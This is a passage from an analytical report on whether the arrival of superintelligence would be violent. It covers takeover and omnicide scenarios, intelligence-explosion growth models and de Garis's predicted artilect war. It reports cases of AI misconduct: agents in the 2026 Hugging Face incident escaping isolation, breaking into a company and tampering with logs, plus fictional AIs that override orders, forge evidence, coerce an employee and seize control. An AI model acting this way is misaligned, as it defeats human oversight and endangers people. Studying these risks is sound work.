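# Would the Transition to Superhuman Machine Intelligence Be Violent? The Case For and Against Apocalyptic AI Scenarios

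## What counts as a violent transition, and who would be its cause

Superhuman machine intelligence, or superintelligence, means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect its arrival to lead to mass destruction by people, who would fight over the machines or use them to fight each other. Others expect the machines to take power and many or all people to die as a result, and a third group expects neither.

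Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, and it is the usual stage before superintelligence. The transition is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI that holds, or could take, most of the power in the world.

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended, even if it is neither malicious nor broken. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. In the argument the paper reconstructs, a very capable machine with a badly stated goal could be dangerous because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. The machine would therefore have a reason to resist people who tried to correct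 it.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power, violently or peacefully. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the term for cases where the systems actively seize power. This excludes cases where a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else, or where the world has grown too complicated for people to control.

The best systems of late 2026 are not superhuman in the sense just given, though in some fields they are well ahead of most experts. They work alone for long stretches, write much of the software at the companies that build them, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Around September 2026, several employees of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist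 Cal Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI can create superintelligent AI. AI capabilities have advanced fast enough in 2026 that such a flat denial is risky.

### Force, deaths and control

Writers often conflate three separate questions about a transition: whether it involves force, how many people it kills, and whether people stay in charge afterwards. Violence is the deliberate use of force, by people or machines, to kill, injure or coerce. If a state sent saboteurs to burn down a rival's empty data centre, that would be violence, but nobody would die and people would still run the world. People can also die without violence, for example if they starve because automated industry has outbid farmers for land and water. And people can lose control without force or deaths, as when governments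 and firms hand one decision after another to machines until no person can take them back.

Bales distinguishes three ways of losing control: domination, when machines hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, when people lose the ability to build a flourishing life; and disenfranchisement, when humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. A well-fed, well-entertained population with no say in anything important would be disenfranchised but perhaps barely incapacitated. Bales treats extinction as separate from all three, but links it to disenfranchisement. At present, people who care whether humanity survives make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

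In this report, an apocalyptic transition is one that ends in human extinction or kills a large share of humanity. Writers use related terms inconsistently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" harm, which they defined as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the same word for risks that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, without requiring that all of them die. Many philosophers use "existential" for any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Swoboda and colleagues propose using it mainly for extinction, after finding that both worried writers and sceptics use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

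A tenth of humanity dead seems a reasonable minimum for "a large share", though the exact figure matters little. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, and a worldwide death toll in that proportion would clearly qualify. A war over AI that killed a million people would be terrible but would fall below the threshold, so someone who predicts such a war needs a further argument to conclude that there would be an apocalypse.

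### The religious pattern

The word "apocalypse" comes from religion, and some scholars think that the expectation of an AI apocalypse does too. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular science books about robots: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) draws the parallel mainly from the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They argue that the body limits the mind, that progress must soon produce machines far more intelligent than people, and that people will then escape death by copying their minds into machines. They also expect to bring back the dead as simulations. Geraci counts Hugo de Garis,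 who foresees a war over whether to build godlike machines at all, among the movement's lesser authors.

Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that engineering alone does not determine what people expect from the machines. Japan has robots too, but the writers who discuss them there draw on Shinto and Buddhism and tell a different story. The Western story has lasted, and Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds that the present-day successors of Moravec and Kurzweil still dream of escaping a broken world and a mortal body.

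However, this thesis does not fully fit the scenarios in dispute. Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists, and Geraci's subject is salvation. A forecast in which everyone dies and no paradise follows keeps only half of the pattern. *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a conditional prophecy that fits more closely, in which a godlike creature is coming, possibly soon, and people will have heaven on earth if they prepare for it and will perish if they do not. The post adds that such claims have rarely been correct.

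Geraci does not say that this counts against the forecasts. He thinks the promises are important "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence where money and public attention go. The origin of a belief can affect how much its popularity counts as evidence. If Western audiences would find this story gripping even in a world of harmless machines, then the number of people who believe it is little evidence that it is true. But whether the machines are dangerous depends on what they will be able and inclined to do, and we can't settle that by studying the history of ideas.

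The poor record of past prophecies is a better objection, because it bears on whether the warnings about AI are true. Its weakness is that it depends on which past warnings they are compared with. One reader of *The AI Messiah* responded with two examples. In the first, a physicist warns in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming. In the second, an Aztec ruler hears in 1519 that strangers have landed and that some priests take them for a returning god. The priests had been wrong every time before, but the invaders still destroyed his civilisation. Compared with new weapons, plagues and conquests, a warning about AI looks much less like a religious prophecy. The same reader called this sort of exchange "base-rate tennis" and thought it should change anyone's opinion only slightly, which seems right.

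Other objections concern the evidence and don't depend on any comparison with religion. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci doubts the forecasts partly because a program that answers email is further from a godlike machine than its champions admit. That gap has narrowed since he wrote. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for offering parables in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead of a theory that data could refute.

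### Four causes, often in one chain

If a large share of humanity did die, it could come about in four broad ways:

- People fight people, over whether to build superhuman machines or over who gets them first, possibly with quite ordinary weapons.
- People use advanced machines to kill.
- People and machines fight each other.
- People die as a side effect of what machines are doing for other reasons, much as the animals in a valley drown when the water rises behind a new dam.

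Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AI systems or humans would be the main cause of harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from 74 published frameworks, and its 2026 version sorts 1,480 of them by cause. It attributes 42% to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans. The other 21% arise from both together or have no clear cause. These figures measure how often writers list a risk, not how likely it is, and they include risks much milder than a violent transition, such as biased hiring software. Slattery and colleagues also warn that the division is too simple, because many risks arise from interaction between people and machines.

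For mass death in particular, the interaction may be the main cause. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman present short fictions about how AI could lead to omnicide, the death of all or almost all humans. They sort such events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. This gives five categories, and a scenario that fits several goes under the earliest in the list. They also borrow the legal idea of transferred intent. A murderer who aims at one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. Similarly, if the makers of a war meant to kill some people and the war kills nearly everyone, it counts as intentional omnicide.

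| Who intended to kill | What happens in the story | What else is in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and come to dominate work and politics. Solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farms, and most people starve. | Some people revolt, and machines kill them. |
| States | Countries trade less and arm more. Drone fleets guard borders under hard-coded "red lines", and one automatic reply sets off the next until the war is global. | Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it hard to reverse and fear looking weak. |
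| Institutions | A robotics firm shoots down foreign spy drones and strikes back without permission. Governments and robotics firms go to war, and one firm releases a pathogen. | The firm holds a private vaccine and hopes to bargain with it. |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Their AI systems train alongside them. |
| AI | A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into copying an AGI for it. The two systems announce that they control the internet, and later clear away the remaining people. | People fight a world war over whether to accept the new rulers. |

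The stories are invented, so they show at most that such chains of events are coherent, but they are useful for the kinds of violence they contain. The one in which the AI systems are to blame includes people fighting people, people fighting machines, and death as a by-product. A minority of humanity, though well over a few per cent, sides with the machines, the rest refuse, and a large portion of the human race dies in the war between the two camps. If an apocalypse means the death of a tenth of humanity, it has probably happened by then, in a war with people on both sides and machines helping one of them. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule for a while. Then the systems harvest the living world, people included, for building material and fuel, which is closer to clearing a forest than to waging a war.

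The first story is odd in the opposite way, because it is listed under "unintentional" even though its machines kill on purpose when people revolt. Critch and Tsimerman can reasonably reply that hunger would have killed most people without any revolt. Still, a survivor would be unlikely to call that transition simply nonviolent.

### Who caused the deaths?

Some popular writing treats people as the real danger. In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the cognitive scientist Bradley Love wrote that if the machines ever come for us, other humans will probably have sent them. More recently, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* expressed less fear of the technology than of the free-market and nationalist beliefs of the people who develop it.

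If this view is stated loosely, nothing could show it to be wrong, which is a defect. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human weakness, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice, so reducing the weakness reduces the threat. Since there are good reasons to reduce it anyway, the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers.

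They object to the starting premise by imagining researchers who work separately, each doing nothing foolish, but whose results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to check for this was itself a human weakness. But by that reasoning, every harm from technology comes from human weakness if one traces the decisions back far enough, which makes the premise trivially true. The premise also no longer helps anyone decide what to do, because finding out which weaknesses matter requires studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

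The claim that a catastrophe was "caused by humans" is informative only if some possible catastrophes would not fit that description. One way to make it informative is to imagine changing the behavior of one party at a time. If the deaths would have happened even if the machines had done exactly what the people in charge of them wanted, then people caused them in a substantive sense. If the deaths would have happened even if the people had taken ordinary care and had no wish to kill, then the machines caused them. Sometimes a change on either side would have prevented the deaths, in which case both were causes.

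Whether the machines or the people using them would cause the violence matters in practice, because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), AGI that does not share human goals threatens to disempower humanity, while AGI that faithfully serves human goals gives people a tool for terrible harm. The paper adds that some influential alignment methods plausibly make misuse easier.

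A state might bomb a rival's laboratory because it fears the rival will soon have superhuman machines. The fight would be over the machines, but they would have done nothing. Making them more obedient would not have saved anyone, and might have frightened the attacker more. People would have caused the deaths in the raid and, by the rule of transferred intent, any deaths that followed if it grew into a nuclear war. The raid would not have happened without the machines, but that does not make them the aggressor, just as oil is not the aggressor in a war over oil.

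**A machine provokes two states into war.** Suppose it forges evidence to persuade each government that the other is about to strike. Humans then do all the killing and fully intend it, so Critch and Tsimerman's rule would put the war under "states", the earliest heading that fits. That seems to misidentify the cause. A machine that did what its operators wanted would not have forged the evidence (unless they wanted the forgery, in which case this is a case of people using machines). But reasonably careful leaders might well have believed it. So the machine is the cause here. The case for blaming it is weaker if the two states were already close to war.

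**An automated system launches on a false alarm.** In Love's example, an AI controls the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. When a reactor melts down in the United States and the power grid fails, the system infers a Soviet attack. The President orders it to stand down, but his voice is shaking, so the system concludes that someone is coercing him and launches. Love blames human incompetence, because the AI was only following its programming, and he points out that people came close to the same kind of mistake without any AI.

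He is surely right that nobody should have built the machine. But every AI follows its programming in that sense, so his excuse is too broad. It would also clear an AI that sets out to conquer the world because its training gave it the wrong goals. He also passes over the fact that, in his story, a person with full authority gave the correct order in time and the machine overrode it. The machine's disobedience and the decision to give it control of the launch both caused the deaths, since nobody would have died if it had obeyed, and the President's order would probably have been enough if people had kept the launch decision for themselves. Saeri and colleagues similarly separate harms that require a human to use AI as a weapon from harms that could result from misuse, misalignment or accident.

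Machines could legally buy up farmland from willing sellers until there is not enough food. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell call such cases "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but they cannot do so in the fictional case that Critch and Russell based on the crash. In that case, automated companies trade more and more with one another, pursuing profit and market share as they learned to from human executives, and gradually use up the arable land, the drinking water and even the oxygen.

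Whether obedient machines would have helped depends on the scenario. In Critch and Russell's, the companies do roughly what their founders asked, so the harm comes from those requests and from the competition that drove out every firm that stayed slower and more human. In Critch and Tsimerman's, the robots are legal persons who answer to no owner, and people contributed decisively years earlier by granting them rights.

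Cause and responsibility are separate questions here. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. A legislature that could have protected farmland and did not would plausibly be responsible on all three counts, though none of its members killed anyone or wished to. That is a serious charge, but it differs from the one in Love's scenario, where machines kill because someone sends them. Buying land is also not violent in itself, but it becomes violent when hungry people climb the fence to plant or take food and a guard, human or machine, uses force to remove them.

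## How fast the transition could be, and what speed changes

In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies use up the farmland gradually, so a legislature has time to stop them. A faster transition would leave it less time, or none. A slow transition lasts many years or decades, with states and societies adapting along the way, while a fast one lasts a few years at most. The main reason to expect a fast one is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "rapid" to mean years of advances within months or less.

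### How AI research could feed on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But each machine may be harder to improve than the last, so the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement adds more research ability than the next round needs.

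Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved program for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. As AI systems take over research tasks, the company in effect gains more researchers, who find ways to run the same AI on fewer chips or train a better one on the same chips. Either way, the company gets more research from its chips, and the cycle repeats.

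The staff of AI researchers could be enormous. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about half a million on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

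To state the growth condition, let *A* be the quality of the software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can supply. Doubling *A* doubles the AI research staff, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. But doubling *A* also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. Together these give

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

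where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the threshold is *r* = 1.

Chan and colleagues use historical estimates from three subfields of AI research, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months because training efficiency has recently been doubling about that fast. The first column below follows their calculation. The last column keeps the same β but lowers λ to 0.90.

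| | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | 8.3 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Pace at the end, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | the same | half as fast |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good in every column. With high returns, the nine doublings take less than a year and a half, and by then what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks. With low returns, they take more than three times as long, and research is slowing down.

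The lower value of λ is plausible. Growth economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers should at most double progress. A λ of 1.40 implies that it multiplies progress by 2.6. A likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from computing power. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias, but they also give reasons why the true returns could be higher: the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. In any case, the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below the threshold.

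### How steep an explosion could get

In the simplest models, capability becomes infinite by a definite date if returns are above the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

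Nobody expects AI capability to literally become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this would require the "generation time", the time one round of AI improving AI takes, to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would climb from its present rate to a much faster one as machines replaced people in the loop, stay there for a while, and then level off as it ran into limits of chips, algorithms or data.

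This makes an explosion less spectacular but not necessarily less dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. He also argues that short-term measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later. That counts against confident forecasts on both sides.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the forecast from AI to technology as a whole. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite this forecast alongside doubts that ideas can get through procurement and production so quickly. A 2026 model by the researcher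 Tom Davidson and colleagues, which covers both hardware and software research, suggests that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

### Bottlenecks and institutions

Rendall and colleagues count *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among what may be the strongest arguments on the other side. Thorstad disputes the premise that self-improvement would keep accelerating long enough to make machines far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up an otherwise fast process, and that physical resources set limits. He adds that even accelerating growth in something like computing power may produce only modest gains in intelligence. His first point concerns β in the growth equation, which the estimates above do not settle.

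His point about slow steps applies to AI research because researchers must test their ideas by running experiments on chips. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. It is unknown whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments already predict some results at large scale, and better methods might allow them to predict more.

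*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related limit. Some new algorithms help only in very large models, so discovering many of them would achieve little until someone built the data centres to use them. People can obstruct that construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

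Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts" that start fast and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that step to zero, the total only halves. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other step too. For the same reason, AI might advance quickly in mathematics and programming, where it can check its answers quickly, but slowly in messier work.

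Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that society will be transformed only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

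This is a good argument about the economy but a weaker reason to expect peace, because a new weapon may not need a regulator's approval as a new drug does. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Slow institutions could therefore delay the defence more than the attack. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept some of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks.

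### How much AI research AI already does

Between January 2025 and May 2026, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent to over 80%. Code is only part of the work, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research. The share of research and development that AI completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, is more telling. Chan and colleagues, also citing Anthropic, report that it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, the fraction of research computing used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

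None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving as a result. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

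These estimates are fragile. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

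Faster AI progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is speeding up the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration, in which Epoch's capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when companies turned to "reasoning" models and a training method called reinforcement learning. AI systems were doing little of the research at the time.

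Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. In their model, this happens if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. Spread evenly, that comes to 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the calculation uses models from the first half of 2026. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

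Estimates also differ on how much a faster workforce would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too pessimistic and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later finding fits that guess better, though METR measured only well-defined tasks. The newest models still fall short on less well-defined work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for employees.

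AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one leading company, but the evidence does not yet show a self-sustaining loop. A few more years of rapid progress look likely even without one.

### Why a fast transition could be more violent

An agreement between rivals tends to last as long as it roughly matches what each could get by fighting. Negotiators need months or years to revise one. At the elevenfold pace in the table, a state that is three months ahead in AI has a lead equal to nearly three years of progress at today's pace. It would still have to turn better AI into military power, which takes longer for drones than for cyberattacks. But the terms its rivals accepted last year could soon look far too generous to one side.

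Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth in power as a cause of war. The side that is falling behind may launch a preventive attack rather than wait, and people may face a similar choice with AI systems that are outgrowing them. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war, each believing it would probably win.

The largest possible shift would give one actor a decisive advantage, a lead big enough to overpower every rival. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others think rivals would soon catch up by spying. Rendall and colleagues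 answer that unfounded fears could still make states quick to fire in a crisis, which could start a war even if no state had a decisive advantage.

Faster progress also leaves fewer chances to learn from failures. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI published an account in July, and outside investigators reported in August. If AI had been advancing ten times as fast, the month between those reports would have brought ten months' worth of progress at the current pace, and the investigators might have been describing an already obsolete system. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would deprive society of warnings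 from AI that is dangerous but not yet overwhelming. He also fears that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors.

### Why it could be less violent

Fighting requires someone able and willing to resist. Suppose a state takes only a week to gain the ability to switch off its rivals' weapons, and they don't know it has anything new. They might have no way to fight and little to gain from trying. If the state instead took ten years to pull slightly ahead, its rivals would see it coming, build up their own forces and perhaps form an alliance against it. A war between two nearly equal sides with advanced weapons could last for years, because neither could win quickly or would have a clear reason to give in.

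Likewise, AI systems vastly more capable than people might take over with almost no resistance, while systems only a little stronger than the human armies facing them might have to fight hard.

This argument is correct as far as it goes, but it depends more on the gap between the sides than on speed. If several countries had an intelligence explosion at about the same time, or if spies spread each advance within weeks, the transition would be fast and the sides would stay nearly equal. That may be the most dangerous combination, since no side could dominate and all would have to make hurried decisions about unfamiliar weapons. A lopsided shift could also be bloody if the weaker side learned of it early and still had nuclear missiles to launch. Even without fighting, the fate of people who could not resist would depend entirely on what the winning government or machine wanted.

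### What each side must assume about speed

People who expect a fight over AI must assume that the transition happens at a moderate speed. Rivals need time to notice they are falling behind, decide to act and move their forces. But the change must also look fast and large enough that waiting, copying or negotiating seems worse than war. An intelligence explosion completed in secret within a few weeks would give rivals little to fight about beforehand, while a spread of AI over fifty years would resemble ordinary economic competition.

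The prediction that machines will suddenly seize power depends on their capabilities growing faster than people can correct the machines. A steady tenfold speed-up might be enough, even if growth is neither infinite nor accelerating. But the gains must extend beyond programming and mathematics to whatever a takeover would require, such as deceiving people, running factories or controlling weapons. A slower takeover is also possible, but those who predict one must explain why people with years of warning would not stop it.

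People who expect slow change to prevent an apocalypse have to show more than they sometimes admit. The bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, courts and factories must also hold back the abilities that matter in a conflict, including hacking and weapons design. People who rely on trade and law to prevent violence must assume that deals can keep up with shifts in power, or that the parties can write terms that survive them. The view that machines would not want to dominate depends least on speed, although a fast transition would leave less time to find out if it was wrong.

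## Would people fight each other over whether to build it?

Hugo de Garis made the best-known forecast of a war between people who want superhuman machines and people who do not in *The Artilect War*. He wrote it in about 2008, while directing a project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain, the kind of work he predicted people would fight over. He expects the war late this century, after decades of machines getting a little smarter every year.

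### The argument

De Garis uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine trillions of trillions of times as capable as a human brain. His argument has five steps:

1. Technology will make artilects possible this century, and commercial and military competition will make it very hard to stop people from building them.
2. Humanity will split over whether to build them. Cosmists will be in favour and Terrans against. A third group, the Cyborgs, will want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains, and the Terrans will treat them as Cosmists.
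3. Both camps will see the stakes as absolute. Cosmists will feel that they are building gods and fulfilling the destiny of the species. Terrans will fear that the artilects will exterminate everyone, including people who never wanted them.
4. The Terrans will attack first, because they could not win once artilects existed. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.
5. Late-21st-century weapons will then kill billions of people.

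The Terrans would attack preventively, justifying it on the grounds that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. In de Garis's scenario, people start to panic as household robots approach human intelligence. Extremists assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans then seize control of the world government that he expects to exist by mid-century and begin a purge, and the Cosmists fight back with their own weapons.

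### Where the billions come from

De Garis gets his death toll by extending the trend in deaths from major wars to the late 21st century. He puts deaths at 1 million in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. On his figures, the toll of the largest wars doubled every 20 to 24 years. At that rate, a great war in 2090 would kill between about 4 and 17 billion people, and the upper figure is about twice the number now alive.

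The result depends heavily on which wars are included in the graph. De Garis leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. The table shows the result if the line starts with that war.

| Start of the line | Deaths in 2090 if the Second World War killed 50 million | Deaths in 2090 if it killed 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic wars, 1 million dead | 3.9 billion | 17 billion |
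| Taiping Rebellion, 20 million dead | 250 million | 1.6 billion |

The lowest figure is well short of a tenth of humanity. The graph also stops in 1945. By De Garis's trend, a great war today should kill between 600 million and 1.8 billion people, yet no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many as the Second World War.

He could answer that the trend concerns how deadly a great war would be, and the world has not had one since. That's fair, and a war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people whatever it was about. But then the graph doesn't show how likely a war over artilects is, so the forecast depends entirely on the earlier steps.

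### Why he expects people to fight people

De Garis told Vice that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines. He expects people to become alarmed before the machines are really clever, and so to fight each other while the machines are still too weak to be anyone's main enemy.

In the same interview, he conceded that artilects might wipe humanity out anyway, perhaps by getting rid of oxygen because it was bad for their circuits, with no more malice than a person who kills bacteria by walking across a carpet. That danger would remain if the Cosmists won the war, or if the alarm never led to one. His argument is about which disaster would come first, so a person could accept it and still think the machines were the greater threat.

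The roboticist Hans Moravec expected a calmer outcome than de Garis did. Hal Finney compared their forecasts in a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). Both men imagined the builders, or Cosmists, leaving for space and the Terrans keeping the Earth. Moravec thought this would bring temporary stability, because the machines would leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. De Garis thought the Terrans would chase the Cosmists into space to destroy them, and the Cosmists would rush to arm themselves in response.

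The disagreement is about whether distance would reassure the Terrans. If they expected the machines to come back stronger, they would see Moravec's quiet period as their last chance to attack. But chasing an enemy across the solar system is expensive and uncertain, and people often put off such a war when the danger is distant. Two groups can hold incompatible views about the future of the species and still not fight, provided they can keep out of each other's way, as they do in Moravec's version.

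### The machines and the two camps

De Garis's predictions about the route to the artilect have not held up. He estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, signalling ten times a second. He expected that by about 2020 a hand-held device could store one bit on every atom and process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which is where the "trillions of trillions" comes from. Nobody has built such a device. He knew that speed alone was not intelligence, and he relied on brain science for the rest. Engineers instead built today's AI mostly by training large neural networks on data.

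Still, his forecast requires only machines far more capable than people, and those look more plausible now than when he wrote. They may also arrive decades earlier than he thought, which would weaken his argument because the Terrans would have much less time to organise.

Hugo de Garis's evidence for an even split is thin. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects (godlike machines) despite the risk of extermination, and the vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. But people who attend talks on this subject are hardly typical. He also noticed that most of them, like him, were highly ambivalent. He took the close vote as a sign that the conflict would be more bitter, but the ambivalence suggests the opposite, because a population in which most people are torn is easier to keep at peace than one made up of two halves that are each certain.

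He told Vice that the choice of whether to build artilects is binary. In practice, a government can also delay the machines, license them, limit their size or restrict them to certain fields, and with so many possible compromises, the dispute need not end in war. A convinced Terran would reply that these measures would still lead to extinction, only more slowly. Some people do reason this way, and one of them apparently acted on that reasoning in April 2026.

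### Attacks and threats so far

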